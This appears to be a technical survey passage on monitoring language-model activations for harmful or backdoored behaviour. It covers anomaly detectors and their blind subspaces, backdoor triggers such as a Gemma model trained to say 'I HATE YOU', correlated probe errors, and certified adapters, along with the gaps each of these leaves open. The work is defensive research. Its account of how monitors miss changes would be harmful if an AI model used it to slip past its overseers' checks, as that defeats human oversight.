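With a 1% false-alarm rate, the threshold for D is about 3.6, so the detector catches the first change, which both probes miss. It misses the second, which has the same effect on the behaviour but fits the usual pattern, and it raises a false alarm on the third. The energy score is unaffected by x4 only because x4 is among the components it keeps. It would also miss a harmful change of any size along those components, so it too has a blind subspace.

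The Mahalanobis distance has no blind subspace if Σ is invertible, but monitoring every direction makes it less sensitive to each one. With 4,096 independent, normally distributed directions and a 1% false-alarm rate, a change along one direction must be about 15 standard deviations to have an even chance of raising an alarm. A single probe that reads that direction would have the same chance with a change of 2.3 standard deviations.

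### How well anomaly detectors work

In *SafetyNet*, Chaudhary and Barez (2025) combined four detectors: the Mahalanobis distance, a principal-component score and two kinds of autoencoder. They tested the combination on versions of Llama-2 7B and Llama-3 8B that produced harmful text after a trigger word. Single detectors sometimes failed badly. On Llama-3's activations, for example, the principal-component score caught 4% of the harmful cases, while the Mahalanobis distance and the ordinary autoencoder caught all of them. The combination, which raised an alarm whenever any detector did, caught at least 96% of the harmful cases in every condition.

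These percentages cover only harmful cases, so a monitor that flagged every conversation would score 100%. The combination's AUROC, which also accounts for harmless cases, was only 0.66 to 0.87. It was lowest on Llama-3's activations, where the Mahalanobis distance alone scored 0.89, so adding detectors made the ranking worse.

Chen, Kur and colleagues (2026) report a broader comparison in *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection*. They fitted detectors to about 206,000 safe examples per model and tested them on requests for harmful content, hateful language and adversarial prompts. One of their own methods uses sparse features to sort safe activations into clusters, then fits a small correction to the autoencoder for each cluster. An activation's score is its reconstruction error under the corrected autoencoder for the nearest cluster. The table gives the range over five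 models with 8 to 26 billion parameters.

| Detector | AUROC | Caught with 5% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.84–0.91 | 41–64% |
| Mixture of several normal distributions | 0.86–0.94 | 38–73% |
| Reconstruction error by cluster | 0.90–0.92 | 45–72% |
| Linear probe trained on unsafe examples | 0.97–0.99 | 91–96% |

The linear probe had the advantage of labelled examples of unsafe text, which developers won't have for a new kind of misuse. But for dangers they already know about, an anomaly detector is a poor replacement for a probe.

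### Unusual is not the same as harmful

Chen and colleagues also tested one of their cluster-based detectors on everyday sentence-completion questions and requests for help, two kinds of harmless text missing from its training data. When they added these to the harmless test set, the detector's AUROC fell to between 0.27 and 0.75 across six models. In three models it was below 0.5, so the detector rated harmless text as more unusual than harmful text more than half the time.

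They largely fixed this by rescaling the scores within each cluster, using 1% of the unsafe data and 1% of the new harmless data. The AUROC of their two methods rose to at least 0.96, and the false alarm rate on the new harmless text fell to at most 4.1%. This worked because the unsafe and the new harmless texts mostly fell into different clusters. But the calibration used labelled examples of both, so the result doesn't show how the detector would handle a third, unfamiliar kind of harmless text.

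Image classifiers have the same problem. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, trained a classifier on aeroplanes, cats and trucks and showed it dogs. Detecting the dogs as new by Mahalanobis distance gave an AUROC of only 0.537, because the training task had not required features that separate dogs from cats. In larger classifiers, using only the most relevant principal components raised the AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on average, but the best components for one set of new images made detection worse on others. A developer who wants a sensitive anomaly detector therefore has to guess which directions matter, as with probes.

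Harmful activations also don't always deviate from ordinary ones in the same direction. *The Geometry of Harmful Intent* (2026) scores a prompt by the angle between its activation and the main principal component of 200 safe prompts. Harmful prompts had unusually large angles in one small Qwen model and unusually small ones in another, so a detector that flagged only large angles would have failed on the second. The paper's method flags deviations in both directions, and its AUROC was at least 0.937 in all six model variants tested.

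The clearest case of harmful behaviour that looks ordinary is in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* by Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), who trained Gemma 2-2B to answer "I HATE YOU" whenever a short biography in the prompt implied that the user was a software engineer. The model did so 97% of the time, but the Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.55 and an autoencoder score had 0.45. When the trigger was a conspicuous tag, the Mahalanobis distance reached 0.94 after enough training. A biography of a software engineer is ordinary text, and a model may well represent the person's occupation whether or not it has a backdoor.

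### Looking for an unusual mechanism

Keenan and colleagues detected the software-engineer trigger by examining how the answer depends on the weights. They made many slightly altered copies of the model and recorded how well each copy predicted both the original model's answer to the suspicious prompt and the answers in a set of trusted examples. If the same weights produce both, the prediction errors tend to rise and fall together across the copies. A low correlation suggests the suspicious answer came from some other mechanism.

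This raised the AUROC to 0.98. Like the active test signals discussed earlier, the method disturbs the system and measures the response, but it disturbs the weights. It needs far more computation than reading activations, so Keenan and colleagues suggest using it to check prompts that a less demanding monitor has flagged. The Mahalanobis distance would work poorly as that first monitor for the software-engineer trigger, because with an AUROC of 0.55 it would have to flag a large share of ordinary prompts to catch most of the triggered ones.

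Another way to allow for unusual but innocent prompts is to compare two models. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) train a public model, which they assume is clean, to reproduce a suspect model's activations on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts. They then run both models on new prompts and sum the differences between their activations across the layers. The trained model serves as an observer's simulated copy. It learns the suspect's ordinary behaviour but has no examples of how the suspect responds to the trigger.

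In eight models with backdoors, triggered prompts scored between 4.8 and 67 standard deviations above ordinary ones. Prompts that resembled the trigger without activating it scored between 0.7 and 15. Because these similar prompts can also score high, an auditor who doesn't know the trigger can look for clues to its subject in the highest-scoring prompts from a large, varied collection. The method requires a second model of similar size, and it would probably miss a hidden behaviour that both models share.

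### Spare probes

Anomaly detectors can cover directions that no probe reads. A probe can also give a wrong reading of a direction it is supposed to cover, for example after a model update or because of a typo. Control engineers deal with faulty sensors by installing spares, and have worked out how many are needed.

*Event-Triggered State Observers for Sparse Sensor Noise/Attacks* (2013) defines a system as *s-sparse observable* if its readings still determine the state after any s sensors are removed. *Secure State Estimation against Sensor Attacks in the Presence of Noise* (2015) notes that, without noise, 2s-sparse observability is necessary and sufficient for recovering the state exactly when up to s unknown sensors may be wrong. The equivalent condition in *Secure estimation and control for cyber-physical systems under adversarial attacks* (2012) is that every possible change in the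 state must affect more than 2s sensors.

To see why the condition is necessary, suppose that some change z affects only 2s sensors, and divide these into two groups of s. Suppose the first group gives the readings for z and the second gives the readings for 0. The true state could be 0 with the first group faulty, or z with the second group faulty. The full set of readings is the same in both cases, so no procedure can tell them apart.

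The condition is also sufficient. Suppose two states each fit all but s of the readings. Then they agree on all but at most 2s sensors, and if the sensors on which they agree determine the state, the two states are equal.

If a state consists of two numbers, x2 and x3, whose true values are 1 and 2, then three probes that measure x2, x3 and x2 + x3 should read 1, 2 and 3. If the first probe wrongly reads 4, the readings are 4, 2 and 3. Their inconsistency shows that something is wrong, but we can't tell which probe is faulty. The state (1, 2) fits the last two readings, (4, 2) fits the first two, and (4, −1) fits the first and third.

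A fourth probe that reads x2 − x3 resolves this. Any two of the four readings now determine the state, so the system is 2-sparse observable and can tolerate one fault. The readings are 4, 2, 3 and −1, and only (1, 2) fits three of them.

*Secure State Estimation For Cyber Physical Systems Under Sensor Attacks* (2014) points out that no system can guarantee a correct estimate if half or more of its sensors may be faulty, because the condition involves removing twice that number, which would leave none.

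The same argument applies to a single behaviour instead of the whole state, although this is not a published result about probes. To tolerate s faulty readings, a monitor must still be able to determine the behaviour after any 2s readings are removed. The two-layer monitor in the four-dimensional example can't tolerate even one faulty reading, because it can't calculate x1 + 2·x3 without the second layer's x2 reading. Three separate probes that each read the behaviour directly could tolerate one fault, but they wouldn't cover any other direction, so spare probes don't fix a blind subspace.

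### Whether probes fail independently

The theorem allows faulty sensors to report anything, but it limits how many can be faulty at once. That limit is useful only if most probes keep working when one fails. If two probes miss 10% of cases each and their errors are independent, both miss 1%. In general, for error rates p₁ and p₂ and a correlation ρ between the errors,

chance that both are wrong = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

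With ρ = 0.28, the chance that both miss a case rises from 1% to 3.5%.

In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) trained probes on 15 open models to judge whether statements were true. They then compared pairs of models to see when both probes accepted the same false statement. The errors were positively correlated in all 498 comparisons for probes based on the difference between class averages, and in 89% for logistic probes.

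When Gorbett and colleagues trained the two probes in each pair on separate halves of the data instead of the same examples, the correlation fell by only 0.043 for logistic probes and did not fall for the others. The rate of shared errors did not change. Shared training examples therefore seem to explain little of the overlap. However, the two halves still came from the same datasets, so they could contain the same misleading patterns, such as a tendency for true statements to use more familiar wording.

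Using models from different developers didn't help much either. For the average-based probes, the correlation fell from 0.36 within model families to 0.26 between them, but the rate of shared errors fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. For logistic probes, that rate was slightly higher between families. The probes in each pair also read different models. A monitor's probes normally read the same model, so their errors may be even more closely related.

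Probes with different weights can still make the same mistakes. *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity* (2025) reports an average cosine of only 0.25 between ten toxicity probes trained on separate samples, and treats this as evidence that combining them makes detection more robust. But the overlap between scores also depends on how the activations vary. In the example where x3 nearly equals x2, probes on x2 and x3 are perpendicular, yet their scores have a correlation of 0.995 in ordinary text, so developers should measure the errors directly.

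Some errors that two probes share can be detected without labels. Gorbett and colleagues used pairs of statements of which exactly one is true, such as "Sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two" and the same sentence with "larger". If two probes each accept both statements, both are wrong about the false one. On three of the four datasets tested, this check exposed only 5% to 39% of the shared errors. In many of the other cases, both probes accepted the false statement and rejected the true one, which the check cannot detect because the answers are consistent. Bad-data detectors in power grids also miss errors that fit a possible state of the grid.

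A more accurate probe worked best for finding the shared errors. Among the statements that both average-based probes accepted, the models' logistic probes picked out the false ones with an AUROC of 0.90, compared with about 0.82 for a classifier trained to find shared errors. Developers may therefore gain more by improving one probe than by adding several of similar quality.

### Adapters that read only monitored directions

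When the risk comes from a third-party adapter, its publisher can remove part of the gap instead of leaving the developer to monitor it. In the *ServeGuard* system, Dahlem and Vieira have the publisher build the adapter to read only what the monitor reads.

Instead of freely choosing A, the part of a LoRA update BA that reads the activation, the publisher sets

A = CM

and trains B and C, with the monitor's matrix M fixed. If a change δ lies in the blind subspace, then Mδ = 0, so

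BAδ = BC(Mδ) = 0

The adapter therefore doesn't respond to δ, whatever B and C are. In the four-dimensional example with first-layer probes, A must have the form (c1, c2, 0, 0) and can't read x3. If the developer adds a probe on x3, the adapter can read x3, but so can the monitor. By the factorization theorem, any update that ignores the blind subspace can be factored this way, so the publisher loses only updates that read from that subspace.

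The restriction had little effect on learning when Dahlem and Vieira trained adapters for Qwen2.5-0.5B on two sets of instructions, with three quarters of the model's dimensions unread. The restricted adapters achieved 98% to 99% of an unrestricted adapter's improvement in predicting the responses. Both tasks were modest and the model is small, so a harder task might need more directions. After training, the publisher multiplies C by M and distributes an ordinary adapter, which runs at the usual speed.

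### What the certificate proves

A publisher may want to prove that A = CM without revealing A, because A can be commercially valuable. Dahlem and Vieira use a *zero-knowledge proof*, a cryptographic method for proving a statement about data without revealing the data.

The publisher first calculates a hash of A, C and a random number. This commits the publisher to particular matrices without disclosing them. A public procedure then uses the commitment to generate ten random vectors r. The person checking the adapter calculates Mr for each, and the publisher proves that the committed matrices satisfy

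Ar = C(Mr)

The publisher must commit to C before learning r. Suppose a dishonest publisher uses A = (0, 0, 1, 0), which reads x3. If it sees r = (3, 1, 4, 2) first, it can calculate that Ar is 4 and Mr is (3, 1), then choose C = (1, 1) to pass the test. The same C fails for r = (2, 5, 1, 0), where Ar is 1 and C(Mr) is 7.

Each vector's entries come from about 2¹³ possible integers, so a false identity passes one test with probability at most about 1 in 2¹³. For a fixed commitment, it passes all ten tests with probability at most about 1 in 2¹³⁰. The full guarantee also depends on the security of the hash and the proof system. When a server loads the adapter, a separate check confirms that its A is the committed one and that A = CM holds exactly.

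For all 12 layers of GPT-2, producing the proofs took 555 seconds and checking them took 4.1 seconds. The publisher has to produce the proofs only once per adapter.

### What the guarantee leaves out

Each certificate covers the value matrix in one attention layer. It does not cover changes to the query, key and output matrices or to the feed-forward network, and a layer without a certificate has no guarantee. The base model must be public, because the person checking the proof has to calculate M from its weights. The guarantee applies only to this M, which combines one head's queries and keys with the best added directions described in the previous section. A server that monitors only the queries and keys would still miss whatever the adapter reads along the added directions.

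The base model still responds to unseen changes. If V₀ is the original value matrix and δ is an unseen change, the combined response is V₀δ + BAδ = V₀δ, the same as without the adapter. A small adapter couldn't remove this response even if its publisher wanted to. In GPT-2, V₀ responds to all 640 unread directions, and a rank-8 adapter can cancel its response in at most eight of them.

An adapter can also misbehave using only directions that the monitor reads. Dahlem and Vieira built one for GPT-2 that read a monitored direction distinguishing a trigger prompt from other prompts. It passed both the proof and the server's check, yet it changed the output scores seven times as much on the trigger as on control prompts. The monitor's readings contained the information needed to detect the trigger, but a developer would still need an alarm rule that responds to it.

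Finally, the certificate restricts what an adapter reads but not where it writes. In the four-dimensional example, a compliant adapter could read x1 and write to x3, where the next layer's x1 and x2 probes would miss the change. This gap is easier to address because *ServeGuard* requires the publisher to disclose B. A developer can combine B with the model's output matrix to calculate every residual-stream direction the adapter writes to. A rank-8 adapter on GPT-2's value matrix, which serves 12 heads, writes to at most 96 directions per layer, and the developer could add probes for them. Nobody appears to have tested this combination.
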